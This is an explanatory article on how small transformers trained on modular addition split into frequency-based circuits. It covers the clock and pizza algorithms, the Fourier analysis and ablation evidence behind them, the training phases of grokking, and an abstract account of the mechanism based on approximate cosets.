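# Decomposing small neural networks trained on algorithmic tasks into separate circuits

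## What does it mean to split a small network into circuits?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. During training, an automatic procedure compares the network's outputs with the right answers and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, repeating this thousands of times. Nobody writes down the method the trained network uses to get from input to output. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to recover that method from the weights and the intermediate values the network computes. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into three steps: break the network into simpler parts, propose what each part does, then test the proposals.

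A circuit is, loosely, a part of a network that does a particular job. Splitting a network into circuits is difficult because its layers and neurons are a poor guide to these jobs, since a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Much of the research on circuits uses very small networks that learn an algorithmic task, meaning one whose correct answer follows from an exact rule.

### One sum through the network

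Modular addition, like adding hours on a clock, means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, the modulus. With a modulus of 113, 50 + 80 gives 17, the remainder when 130 is divided by 113. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a small transformer to do this, and it has become the standard test case. Transformers are the type of network behind AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. This one has a single layer, compared with 96 in GPT-3.

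The input is a row of three symbols, in this case 50, 80 and an equals sign, and the network gives its answer at the equals sign. Each symbol enters as a list of zeros with a single 1 marking which symbol it is. The embedding, a matrix of weights, replaces that list with 128 numbers for that symbol. The network then adds a second list of 128 numbers, entry by entry, that depends only on the symbol's position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the resulting list the residual stream. Every later stage takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in, so at any point the stream is the sum of the initial list and the outputs of the stages so far.

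At first the stream at the equals sign contains nothing about 50 or 80. Attention, the only stage that moves information between positions, brings it in. The network has four parallel attention heads. Each head scores the three positions and uses the softmax formula to turn the scores into proportions that add up to one. It then compresses the 128 numbers at each position to 32, mixes the compressed lists in those proportions and expands the mixture back to 128. In the trained network the equals sign gives itself only 0.1 to 0.4 percent of the attention, so each head effectively blends information from the two numbers. The four outputs are added together in the stream, so it makes sense to ask what one head contributes.

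Next come 512 neurons. Each one multiplies the 128 numbers by 128 weights of its own, adds up the products and applies the ReLU function, which leaves a positive total alone and turns a negative one into zero. The result, times a second set of 128 weights, goes back into the stream. Finally the unembedding matrix converts the stream into 113 logits, one score for each possible answer. Writing x for the stream at the equals sign after attention, the last two stages are

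logits = W_U (x + W_out ReLU(W_in x))

where W_in and W_out hold the neurons' incoming and outgoing weights and W_U is the unembedding.

If training has gone well, the logit for 17 is the largest. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The loss, the error that training is meant to reduce, is the negative logarithm of the probability on the right answer. Spreading the probability evenly over all 113 answers would give a loss of about 4.7. The trained network's loss on sums left out of training was 0.00000024, which corresponds to putting all but about one four-millionth of the probability on the right answer.

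The network has a little over 226,000 weights, which stay the same for every sum once training ends. The numbers in the stream and the outputs of the neurons, called activations, change with each input.

### Why arithmetic

The addition network has 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs. A computer can run the network on all of them, so researchers can check a proposed account of how it works against every case. A language model has far too many possible inputs for that, so any claim about what it always does is based on a sample.

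*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022), which made such tasks popular, compares them to Sudoku. The full set of sums forms a table, and the network is trained on some of the cells (30 percent in Nanda and colleagues' work) and has to fill in the rest. Nothing in the input marks 50 as a number or as next to 51, so any numerical order inside the network must come from training. Multiplying nonzero numbers modulo 113 is therefore the same task for the network as adding modulo 112, since renaming the symbols turns one table into the other. Researchers can also repeat the experiments quickly on a single graphics processor.

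Knowing the correct answers to a task does not reveal how a network computes them. The addition network places its numbers around circles and adds angles. Nobody programmed this method, and researchers worked it out only afterwards. Training on an exact rule also doesn't always produce a network worth taking apart. On x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, Power and colleagues' networks memorised the table cells they saw but never learned to predict the rest, even when trained on 95 percent of the table.

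Power and colleagues first reported grokking on these tasks: a network memorises its training examples and, long afterwards, suddenly starts to get unseen cases right. On division modulo 97, training accuracy was nearly perfect within 1,000 steps, but accuracy on the unseen half of the table took close to a million steps to reach that level. Nanda and colleagues' networks grokked only with weight decay (a steady pull of all weights towards zero) or a similar pressure. However, *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) argues that weight decay is not necessary, and Power and colleagues' million-step run used none.

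### Features, bases and circuits

The 512 neuron activations for one input can be treated as a point in 512-dimensional space. A feature is a quantity that the network represents internally, usually as a direction in such a space, and the feature's value is how far the point lies along that direction. In the addition network, for example, the point's position along one direction closely approximates the cosine of an angle proportional to a + b, where a and b are the two numbers being added.

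Researchers do not agree on a much stricter definition than this. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, use "feature" only for units that cannot be broken down further. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, require a feature's activation to predict some concept and to causally affect how the network handles it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists single neurons, directions and pieces of circuits among the things called features. For small arithmetic networks, the word usually means a direction.

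Describing a point by coordinates requires a basis, a choice of directions to measure along. Changing the basis changes the coordinates but not the network's function. The residual stream has no special basis. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole stream, and every matrix that connects to it to match, would leave the network's behaviour identical. The same is not true of the neurons, because ReLU acts on each coordinate separately. For example, if two neurons have totals of 1 and −1, ReLU gives (1, 0). Rotating the pair counterclockwise by 45 degrees, applying ReLU and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead. The neurons' own axes are therefore special in that layer, although features don't necessarily line up with them.

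Features cannot each line up with their own neuron if there are more features than neurons. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) describes a small network that stores five features in two dimensions by arranging them as a pentagon. The overlap causes interference. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at strength 1 also registers as about 0.31 on each neighbour. A later ReLU can remove small false readings, provided that few features are active at once. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis.

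A circuit is a set of features and the connections between them that together carry out one identifiable part of a computation. In the addition network, a natural candidate is a group of neurons that all use the same circle of angles, plus the weights into and out of those neurons.

The basic way to check such a candidate is ablation, which means removing or replacing part of the activations or weights to see what depends on it. Researchers often set the chosen values to zero, or to their average over all inputs, and measure the change in loss. When Nanda and colleagues zeroed the attention heads, the loss went to 24.3, far higher than it would be if the model spread probability evenly over the outputs. Performance did not change when they removed the small amount of attention from the equals sign to itself.

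### Finding better directions

Features may not line up with neurons, so researchers often use three standard mathematical tools to look for other directions.

In a layer with two neurons, each input can be plotted as a dot, with the first neuron's activation on the horizontal axis and the second's on the vertical axis. If the activations each have a variance of 1 and tend to rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9, the dots form a long cloud tilted at 45 degrees. Principal component analysis (PCA) rotates the axes so that the first runs along the length of the cloud and the second across its width. The first axis then carries 95 percent of the variation, so discarding the second looks safe.

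Singular value decomposition can be applied to a matrix of weights. A two-by-two matrix, for example, turns a circle into an ellipse. The decomposition finds the two perpendicular directions in the circle that become the long and short axes of the ellipse. It also finds the factor by which the matrix stretches each direction, called its singular value. If one singular value is zero, the ellipse flattens to a line, and moving the input along the corresponding direction doesn't change the output.

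This can contradict PCA. Suppose the next layer uses only the difference between the two neurons. Then only the direction across the cloud affects anything downstream, even though the long axis accounts for 95 percent of the variation.

A layer with ReLUs is nonlinear, so it does not generally map circles to ellipses. Near almost any point, though, it maps a tiny circle around the point to a tiny ellipse, possibly a flattened one. The matrix that describes this local behavior is the Jacobian. Each entry is a derivative that gives the rate at which one output changes as one input changes. With inputs x and y and outputs ReLU(x − y) and x + y, the Jacobian at the point (2, 1) has rows (1, −1) and (1, 1). At (1, 2) the ReLU is off, and the first row becomes (0, 0). Because the Jacobian depends on the input, any method that uses one basis for all inputs has to combine their Jacobians.

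Sharkey and colleagues emphasise that PCA and singular value decomposition cannot return more directions than the space has dimensions. On the pentagon, they would give only two directions for five features.

### Three meanings of "separable"

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) assume that a typical network is modular, with distinct parts that do different things on different inputs. They note that otherwise no one could divide it into separable units. But researchers mean at least three things when they call circuits separable.

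Splitting a network into circuits can mean finding circuits that interact weakly. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, draw an interaction graph, which has a node for each feature and edges that show how strongly a feature in one layer affects a feature in the next. Circuits that are separable in this sense appear as clusters with many strong edges inside and few leading out. The ideal measure would be the number of nodes that must be removed to disconnect a cluster from the rest, but this takes a lot of computation, so they compare the edges within clusters to the edges between them.

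A second meaning is that the other circuits should still work when one is removed. Nanda and colleagues tried this by removing the wave frequencies in the addition network's logits one at a time. Removing any of five "key frequencies" raised the loss considerably, while removing any of the other 51 did not raise it.

The third meaning is to split the network's weights into parts that add up, entry by entry, to the original weights. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) try to do this in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. This requirement is stricter than asking that the parts together reproduce the network's behaviour, since two networks with different weights can behave identically.

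A decomposition may satisfy one of these and fail another. It is easy to find parts that add up to the whole, because any matrix is the sum of a random matrix and whatever remains. Even a sensible split can fail to show the underlying mechanisms. Braun and colleagues give the example of describing a network neuron by neuron, which is perfectly accurate but doesn't reveal the mechanisms because each neuron may take part in several. They therefore also require that the network need only a few of the parts on any one input, and that each part be as simple as possible.

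Removing circuits one at a time can mislead as well. If a network contains two copies of the same circuit and either is enough, each copy looks unnecessary until someone removes both. The later method in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* therefore requires that any combination of the parts not needed for a given input can be removed.

Most neurons in the addition network work with a single key frequency, so the circuits for different frequencies hardly mix and are highly separable by the first meaning. But their contributions add up in the logits, and the network needs all five to pick out the right answer with confidence. Removing one circuit raises the loss, even though the other four still compute what they did before.

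## How does a small transformer add numbers modulo 113?

The trained network represents each number as an angle and adds by rotating, like the hour hand of a clock. Five hours after ten o'clock, the hand has turned five twelfths of a circle and points at three. Nanda and colleagues worked out this method on one network, their "mainline" model, and then repeated the main checks on others. They call it Fourier multiplication, and later papers call it the clock algorithm.

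### The algorithm

A wave of frequency k goes through k full cycles as its input runs through the 113 numbers. Its angle at the number a is w_k a, where w_k = 2πk/113. For each of a few frequencies, the embedding turns a and b into cos(w_k a), sin(w_k a), cos(w_k b) and sin(w_k b).

Attention and the neurons multiply these in pairs and combine the products using the standard formulas for adding angles. With A for the angle w_k a and B for the angle w_k b, the formulas are

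cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

For every possible answer c, with C for its angle w_k c, the output weights then compute

cos(A + B − C) = cos(A + B) cos C + sin(A + B) sin C

and add up the results for the different frequencies. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is a whole number of turns. That happens when c is the remainder of a + b, so the right answer gets the largest logit.

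In the case of 50 + 80 at frequency 14, 14 × 50 = 700, which is 22 more than a multiple of 113, so the wave at 50 is 22/113 of a turn past its starting point, or about 70 degrees. At 80 it is at about 328 degrees. The cosine and sine are 0.341 and 0.940 for 50, and 0.849 and −0.528 for 80. The first formula gives 0.341 × 0.849 + 0.940 × 0.528, or about 0.786, and the second gives about 0.619. These are the cosine and sine of about 38 degrees, the angle of 17 at this frequency. The network doesn't need a separate step to subtract 113 from 130, because the wave repeats every 113 numbers, so 130 and 17 have the same angle.

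### Why one frequency is not enough

At frequency 14, the correct answer, 17, scores 1, but the wrong answers 9 and 25 each score cos(2π/113), or about 0.9985. Both are 8 away from 17, and 14 × 8 = 112 is one step short of a full turn of 113. Every other frequency also gives two wrong answers this score, but the pair is different each time. Because 113 is prime, each frequency places the 113 possible answers at 113 evenly spaced points around the circle, so the correct answer always has a neighbour on each side.

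A gap of 0.0015 between logits produces almost no preference after the softmax. To match the mainline model's loss with one frequency, the output weights would have to multiply the cosine by about 10,000, and weight decay works against weights that large. Several frequencies together need far less, because their near misses fall on different answers. The mainline model uses 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With equal weights, they give these scores:

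| Frequency | Right answer | 1 away | 8 away | 16 away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.712 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.367 | −0.990 | 0.962 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.651 | 0.819 | 0.341 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.692 | 0.986 | 0.945 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.969 | −0.418 | −0.651 |
| Total | 5 | −1.97 | 1.40 | 2.59 |

For 50 + 80, the strongest wrong answers are now 1 and 33, each 16 away from the correct answer, 17. The gap between the correct answer and its closest rivals has grown from 0.0015 to 2.41, and multiplying the total by about 7 would be enough to match the model's loss. In the real network, the waves for 42 and 52 are about 1.5 times as strong as the other three. Networks trained from other random starting weights use different frequencies, often only three or four.

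### Finding the waves in the weights

The first clue was that plots of attention and neuron activations for all pairs of inputs showed regularly repeating patterns. The discrete Fourier transform is the standard tool for analyzing such patterns. It rewrites any list of 113 numbers as a constant plus a cosine and a sine at each of 56 frequencies. This is a change of basis with 113 coordinates before and after, so it loses no information.

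Nanda and colleagues applied a Fourier transform to the embedding, treating each of the 128 coordinates as a list of 113 values, one per number. Only six frequencies had any appreciable size. If the network didn't use waves, the frequencies would be roughly equal in size. The network can store a wave without any computation because the embedding is a lookup table that can assign any value to any number.

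Multiplying the waves is harder, because most of a transformer only adds up its inputs with fixed weights. The network does it in two places. One is attention. The share of attention that a head gives to the first number is close to

0.5 + α(cos(wa) − cos(wb)) + β(sin(wa) − sin(wb))

with a single frequency for each head: 35 for one, 52 for another and 42 for the remaining two. This formula explains 98 to 99 percent of the variation. Suppose for simplicity that β is zero and that the head copies cos(wa) from the first position and cos(wb) from the second. Its output is then 0.5(cos(wa) + cos(wb)) + α(cos(wa) − cos(wb))², and expanding the square gives a term in cos(wa) cos(wb), the product that the algorithm needs.

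The heads for 35 and 52 do roughly this. The two heads for 42 have opposite values of α and β and nearly identical outputs, so the products cancel when the stream adds them together, leaving a stronger copy of the original waves at all five frequencies. Nanda and colleagues speculate that weight decay keeps the embedding small and that these two heads make up for it.

The ReLU neurons supply the other products. Nanda and Lieberum (2022), in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, the first write-up of this research, give the example of ReLU(0.5 + cos(wa) + cos(wb)), which is close to

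0.71 + 0.695 cos(wa) + 0.695 cos(wb) + 0.43 cos(wa) cos(wb)

If cos(wb) is 1, the ReLU's input is always positive, so any change in cos(wa) changes the output. If cos(wb) is −1, the ReLU outputs zero unless cos(wa) is above 0.5. The effect of a therefore depends on b, and the product term captures that dependence.

A real neuron produces a mixture of useful and useless terms. Up to a common scale, the products in the mainline model's neuron 0, which has frequency 42, are 36(cos(wa) sin(wb) + sin(wa) cos(wb)) − 10 cos(wa) cos(wb) + 38 sin(wa) sin(wb). The angle formulas turn this into

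36 sin(w(a + b)) − 24 cos(w(a + b)) + 14 cos(w(a − b))

The last term depends on the difference between the inputs, which the algorithm doesn't use. The neuron also has terms in a alone and in b alone. Most of these unwanted terms cancel when the output weights add up many neurons. For example, the weighted sum over neurons for the cosine at frequency 14 is 44.6 cos(wa) cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa) sin(wb). The two coefficients are almost equal in size, so the sum is nearly a multiple of cos(w(a + b)). Across the five frequencies, a single cosine or sine of w(a + b) explains between 93 and 98 percent of the variation in such sums.

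### Neurons grouped by frequency

The neurons affect the logits through two matrices, W_out and then W_U. Their product W_L, the neuron-to-logit map, has 113 rows and 512 columns, so its rank could be as high as 113. In the mainline model its rank is effectively 10, with one cosine and one sine direction for each of the five frequencies. The part of W_L outside these ten directions is less than 0.55 percent of its size. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (Mehendale and Chopra, 2026) found that transformers of the same design trained modulo 97 used similarly few directions. Their embeddings used about four frequencies each, and about eight directions were enough to keep 99 percent of the test accuracy.

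The neurons also divide by frequency. For each of 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula using only one frequency (a constant, the waves in a and b, and their products) explains more than 85 percent of the variation in the neuron's activation. Nanda and colleagues sorted these 433 by frequency and looked at the output weights of each group. The 44 neurons of frequency 14 write almost only to the cosine and sine of frequency 14 in the logits. The other groups follow the same pattern, so each group forms a nearly self-contained circuit between the attention layer and the logits.

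In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain that this division arises during training, as frequencies compete inside each neuron. At the start, a neuron's random weights contain a little of every frequency. They prove, for a simplified two-layer network without attention, that the frequency with the largest initial size and the best match between its input and output waves grows exponentially faster than the rest. In their experiments modulo 23, all 512 neurons ended up with a single frequency each.

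The result does not hold for every network. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, 2026) shows that training a one-neuron network need not lead to a single frequency. The task alone therefore does not guarantee the clean division found in the larger networks, which also depends on their design and training.

He and colleagues also explain how neurons in a group cancel each other's unwanted terms. Each neuron's wave has its own starting angle φ. The neuron receives cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ), and its output weight for answer c is proportional to cos(wc + 2φ), with twice the starting angle. If the neuron squares its input, which makes the algebra easier than a ReLU, its contribution to the logit for c is

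2 cos²(w(a − b)/2) × [1 + cos(w(a + b) + 2φ)] × cos(wc + 2φ)

The starting angles φ within a group are spread almost evenly around the circle, so averaging over them removes the terms that contain φ and leaves cos²(w(a − b)/2) × cos(w(a + b − c)). The first factor weakens the group's signal for some pairs of inputs, but the peak stays at the right answer because this factor is the same for every c.

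Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, found the same doubling of angles in transformers with ReLU neurons. Their models add modulo 59 with attention fixed at one half, and use a variant known as the pizza algorithm. The sum over the neurons in a group approximates an integral:

∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

where φ runs once around the circle. Each neuron acts like one of the thin rectangles in a school method for estimating the area under a curve. In the model they studied most closely, the neurons' sum differed from the exact integral by 3 to 5 percent.

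### Removing and replacing parts

Patterns in the weights could have little effect on the network's answers, so Nanda and colleagues removed parts of the mainline model or replaced them with what the algorithm predicts, then measured the loss on sums outside the training set.

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the attention softmax with a straight-line approximation | 2.12 × 10⁻⁷ |
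| Replace 433 neurons with their single-frequency formulas | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the waves in a + b in the neurons | 5.54 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the ten directions of W_L in the neurons | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |
| Keep only the five key frequencies in the logits | 7.24 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Replace the logits with a fitted sum of five cosines | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Set the direct path around the neurons to zero | 9.12 × 10⁻⁷ |
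| Set that path to its average | 7.25 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Set the direct path around attention to zero | 19.1 |

Removing the ten directions does more damage than any other change to the neurons. It raises the loss to 5.27, while assigning equal probability to all 113 answers would give only 4.7. The ten directions therefore carry the computation, and the rest of the activations are of no use for unseen sums.

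The stream can reach the output by a direct path around the neurons. Removing this path roughly triples or quadruples the loss but leaves accuracy unchanged, and the researchers ignore it in their analysis. The direct path around attention contains only the fixed numbers for the equals sign. These numbers don't depend on a or b, but they give every neuron a constant offset, and the network fails without this offset.

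Five of the changes lower the loss, which suggests that the network computes the waves plus some noise, and that the replacement removes the noise. The lower loss also shows that the replacement is not an exact copy. The fitted sum of five cosines explains 95 percent of the variation in the 1.4 million logits (113 possible answers for each of 12,769 sums), and the 5 percent it leaves out slightly raises the network's loss.

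The low loss of the fitted sum shows that the waves are present and strong, but little about how the network produces them. A sum of these cosines with large enough positive weights gives the right answer whatever network it came from. Replacing the 433 neurons gives stronger evidence, because the replacement keeps each neuron's useless terms as well as its useful ones, and the loss rises by only 3 percent.

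The pattern held in four more networks that differed only in their random starting point. Removing all the key frequencies raised their losses from about 2 × 10⁻⁷ to between 6.5 and 11, while removing everything else lowered them to about 6 × 10⁻⁸. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) applies similar checks to networks trained modulo 31, comparing the strongest frequencies with randomly chosen ones. A standard network and one trained with a different learning rule both relied on a small set of input frequencies.

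### How the circuit forms during training

The mainline model groks after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data). Nanda and colleagues wanted to know whether the circuit appears then or earlier, so they turned two of their ablations into measures they could track throughout training.

Restricted loss is the loss after deleting everything from the logits except a constant and the key-frequency waves in a + b. It falls when these waves alone become good enough to give the right answers.

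Excluded loss is the loss on the training sums after deleting only the waves at the circuit's five frequencies. The deletion should barely raise the loss if the network has memorised its answers, because there is no reason for memorised answers to be concentrated at those frequencies. It raises the loss more once the network relies on the circuit for the same sums.

In the mainline run, the two measures divide training into three phases:

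- **Memorisation, up to epoch 1,400.** The training loss and excluded loss fall together, while the restricted loss and the loss on unseen sums stay high.
- **Circuit formation, from 1,400 to 9,400.** The training loss and the loss on unseen sums barely change. Excluded loss rises, restricted loss begins to fall and the weights shrink. The network is moving from memorised answers to the circuit, though its ordinary performance does not show it.
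- **Cleanup, from 9,400 to 14,000.** The weights shrink sharply, the embedding and output weights concentrate on fewer frequencies, and the loss on unseen sums suddenly drops.

By this account, performance jumps when the network loses its memorised answers, which had been masking a circuit that already worked. The proposed cause is weight decay, since the circuit can reach the same training loss with smaller weights. In a run without weight decay, the excluded loss never rose, which suggests that the circuit never formed. He et al. also describe memorisation followed by two phases in which weight decay removes noise and refines the waves.

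Mehendale and Chopra computed both measures for 29 transformers trained to add modulo 97. They define the onset of generalisation as the first step with 95 percent accuracy on unseen sums, which came between steps 6,500 and 21,000. On average, restricted loss had completed half its fall 1,966 steps before the onset, and excluded loss had completed half its rise 1,026 steps before it. But 3,000 steps before the onset, accuracy was already 16 percent, compared with 1 percent for guessing. As accuracy rose from 16 to 58 percent, average excluded loss rose from 4.8 to 14.7. In these runs the circuit took over while accuracy was visibly improving, so the phases overlap more than in the mainline run.

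The early signal is also much weaker on at least one other task. Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, trained networks to tell whether two numbers are both odd or both even. After a plateau of thousands of epochs, their version of restricted loss began to fall only about 50 epochs before the ordinary test loss did.

Some signs of wave-like structure do not reliably predict that a circuit will form. Mehendale and Chopra measured how closely the embedding resembles single waves over the course of training. This measure rose before the onset in nearly every network that generalised, but it also rose in all seven networks that never generalised.

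Restricted and excluded loss are also limited as forecasts because, as Barez and colleagues point out, researchers usually derive such measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages of training. Someone watching the mainline run at epoch 5,000 would not have known which five frequencies to keep. Nanda and colleagues mention a partial remedy, computing excluded loss for each of the 56 frequencies and taking the highest, but they still cannot predict when the jump will come. Nanda and Lieberum add that their calculation of excluded loss fits the waves to the logits for all sums, so it uses unseen sums even though it measures the loss on training ones.

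### Manual work and loose ends

Of the network's 512 neurons, 79 do not meet the 85 percent threshold for a single frequency, although Nanda and colleagues describe the network as fully reverse-engineered. The test that replaced the other 433 neurons left these 79 untouched, so it gives no evidence about them. The test with the ten directions does cover them, and its result implies that anything they contribute outside those directions is unnecessary, but it leaves their contribution within those directions unexplained.

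Nanda and Lieberum report a group of neurons that matches no particular frequency and is active on every input. Because the ReLU does not change the values of these neurons, they can pass on products that attention has already made but cannot create new ones. The researchers did not know why the network has these neurons, or why its embedding contains a sixth frequency, 31, that the network's neurons do not use. They stopped their analysis before epoch 43,000, when the network went through another small change and began to pay significant attention to the equals sign. In a later review of the project, Nanda acknowledged that some details of the model remained unclear.

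The single-frequency formulas describe what each neuron outputs, with coefficients fitted to its activations on all 12,769 inputs. Yip and colleagues object that this leaves the neuron layer a black box, because it describes the layer's inputs and outputs well but doesn't explain how the layer turns one into the other. They use an integral to explain this step for networks with fixed attention. The integral doesn't apply directly to the mainline model, because that model's attention varies with the input and two of its heads multiply waves before the neurons do.

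People made all the important choices in the analysis. They noticed the repeating patterns, chose the Fourier basis, selected the frequencies that stood out in W_L, set the threshold for sorting neurons and found the formula for the attention heads. Nanda and colleagues say this took significant manual effort and that larger models would need automated methods. Later researchers have tried to recover the frequencies without choosing a Fourier basis in advance.

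*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that networks trained to multiply modulo a prime also use the clock algorithm, but that the ordinary Fourier transform is the wrong basis for seeing it. Every nonzero number modulo a prime is a power of some fixed number, and multiplying two numbers adds their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which leaves a remainder of 5. With a Fourier transform that follows the exponents, the network's embedding reduces to a few frequencies and its neurons fall into groups. With the ordinary transform, the network appears to use nearly all frequencies, which suggests a messier algorithm than the one for addition.

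## Do networks trained on modular arithmetic all find the same circuits?

Nanda and colleagues' network adds numbers by adding angles, a method known as the clock algorithm. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained very similar transformers to add modulo 59 and found that some used a different method, the pizza algorithm. Other researchers have since argued that the two are versions of a single algorithm. The disagreement is partly about what the networks do and partly about how much detail a description of an algorithm should include.

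### Adding angles or averaging points

Both methods place every number on a circle. The pizza algorithm computes the answer from the midpoint between the points for a and b, which lies inside the circle, rather than by adding their angles.

On a clock face, the midpoint between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and the midpoint between 6 and 10 lies in the opposite direction, toward 8. Both pairs add up to 4 on a 12-hour clock, and all other pairs that add up to 4 have their midpoints on the same line through 2 and 8. Each possible answer has its own line, and the lines cut the clock face into slices, like a pizza.

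At a frequency with angle w per unit, the midpoint is at

cos(w(a − b)/2) × [cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)]

The angle in the brackets is half the one the network needs. The factor in front can also be negative, which moves the point to the opposite side. Absolute values solve both problems, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t whatever the signs, and a pair of ReLUs can compute an absolute value: |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The logits for an answer c at one frequency are then roughly

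clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, and it makes the pizza algorithm unreliable for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, so the midpoint can't distinguish a sum of 8 from a sum of 10. With an odd modulus, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but the signal is still weak for pairs that are nearly opposite.

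Which method a network learns depends largely on its attention. Learned attention can supply some of the products of waves that the clock method needs. Uniform attention always gives every position the same weight, so it can only average the two embeddings, which is the first step of the pizza method.

### Telling the two apart

Zhong and colleagues compared one transformer with uniform attention and one with learned attention. They first reduced each embedding to two of its principal components, which left the network with a single circle. In the uniform-attention network, the pizza formula then explained about 99 percent of the variation in the logits and the clock formula about 75 percent.

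That network got only 33 percent of sums right with one circle and 91 percent with three. It had several pizza circuits, each unreliable for pairs of numbers nearly opposite on its circle. Together they were more accurate, because a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is usually not on another. Each of the three main circles also had a weaker circle paired with it, on which those nearly opposite numbers were neighbours. With all six circles the network reached 100 percent accuracy, which the learned-attention network reached with three.

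*The Clock and the Pizza* uses two measures to sort many networks automatically. One of them, distance irrelevance, groups the input pairs by their difference, a − b, and takes the standard deviation of the correct answer's logit within each group. The score is the average of these standard deviations divided by the standard deviation over all pairs. In a pizza network, pairs with the same difference have the same weakening factor, so the logit hardly varies within a group and the score is low. The score was 0.17 for the uniform-attention network and 0.85 for the other network.

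Gradient symmetricity measures how similarly a logit responds to small changes in the embedding of a and in the embedding of b. It is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. A network that uses only the average of the embeddings responds identically to both, so it should score 1. In the clock, the effect of changing a depends on b and vice versa, so the gradients differ. The averaging network scored 0.99 and the clock network scored 0.33.

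They then trained transformers with different blends of uniform and learned attention. The algorithm changed fairly sharply from pizza to clock as the learned share increased from one network to the next. Wider networks needed a larger share of learned attention to use the clock. Networks near the boundary may use both algorithms, with some circles working as clocks and others as pizzas.

These results cover only networks with circular embeddings, which were a minority. Among transformers that reached perfect accuracy, 34 percent of those with one layer passed the test for circularity, and between 6 and 12 percent of those with two to four layers did. Some of the others arranged their numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later work. However, a network can fail the test and still compute with waves, because the test requires each of the four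 largest principal components to be almost a pure wave and rejects a component that mixes two frequencies.

### The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clocks, pizzas and networks without attention all carry out one abstract algorithm. They start from a model of a single neuron. Before the ReLU, a "simple neuron" has the value

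cos(2πf(a − s)/n) + cos(2πf(b − t)/n)

where n is the modulus, f the neuron's frequency, and s and t are shifts. Its output weight for answer c is proportional to cos(2πf(c − s − t)/n).

With a modulus of 6, a wave of frequency 2 repeats every three numbers. It takes the same value on 0 and 3, on 1 and 4, and on 2 and 5 (these pairs are called cosets), so a neuron with this frequency can only detect the remainder after division by 3. A wave of frequency 3 separates only even numbers from odd ones. For 5 + 5, the first wave narrows the answer to 1 or 4 and the second to 0, 2 or 4, which leaves 4. The Chinese Remainder Theorem guarantees that combining remainders like this leaves one answer whenever the modulus is a product of numbers with no common factor.

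A prime modulus such as 7 has no such groups, because every wave puts the seven numbers at different points on its circle. But each wave puts some numbers close together. If the answer is 0, the numbers closest to it form the group 6, 0, 1 with it at frequency 1, the group 3, 0, 4 at frequency 2, and the group 2, 0, 5 at frequency 3. Only 0 is in all three. McCracken and colleagues call a run of neighbours on such a circle an approximate coset. In their example, a wave of frequency 11 puts numbers six apart at exactly the same point modulo 66. Modulo 67, it puts them one sixty-seventh of a turn apart, so the neuron treats them almost alike.

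The network's sum of cosines has an effect similar to intersecting sets. The researchers prove that simple neurons in the first layer activate only on approximate cosets, and that later neurons activate on combinations of them. This follows fairly directly from the shape of a wave, which is positive over one unbroken stretch of its circle.

Their theorem about the number of frequencies is more informative. Suppose the logits are a sum of m cosines with equal weights and randomly chosen frequencies. With probability at least ρ, the correct answer beats every wrong one by more than δm if

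m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

With δ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, six frequencies are enough for a modulus of 113, and nine are enough for a modulus a hundred times larger, because the number required grows only logarithmically with n. The bound is conservative. With equal weights, the five frequencies in Nanda and colleagues' network leave a gap of about 0.48 per frequency, but the formula requires 15 frequencies to guarantee a gap that large.

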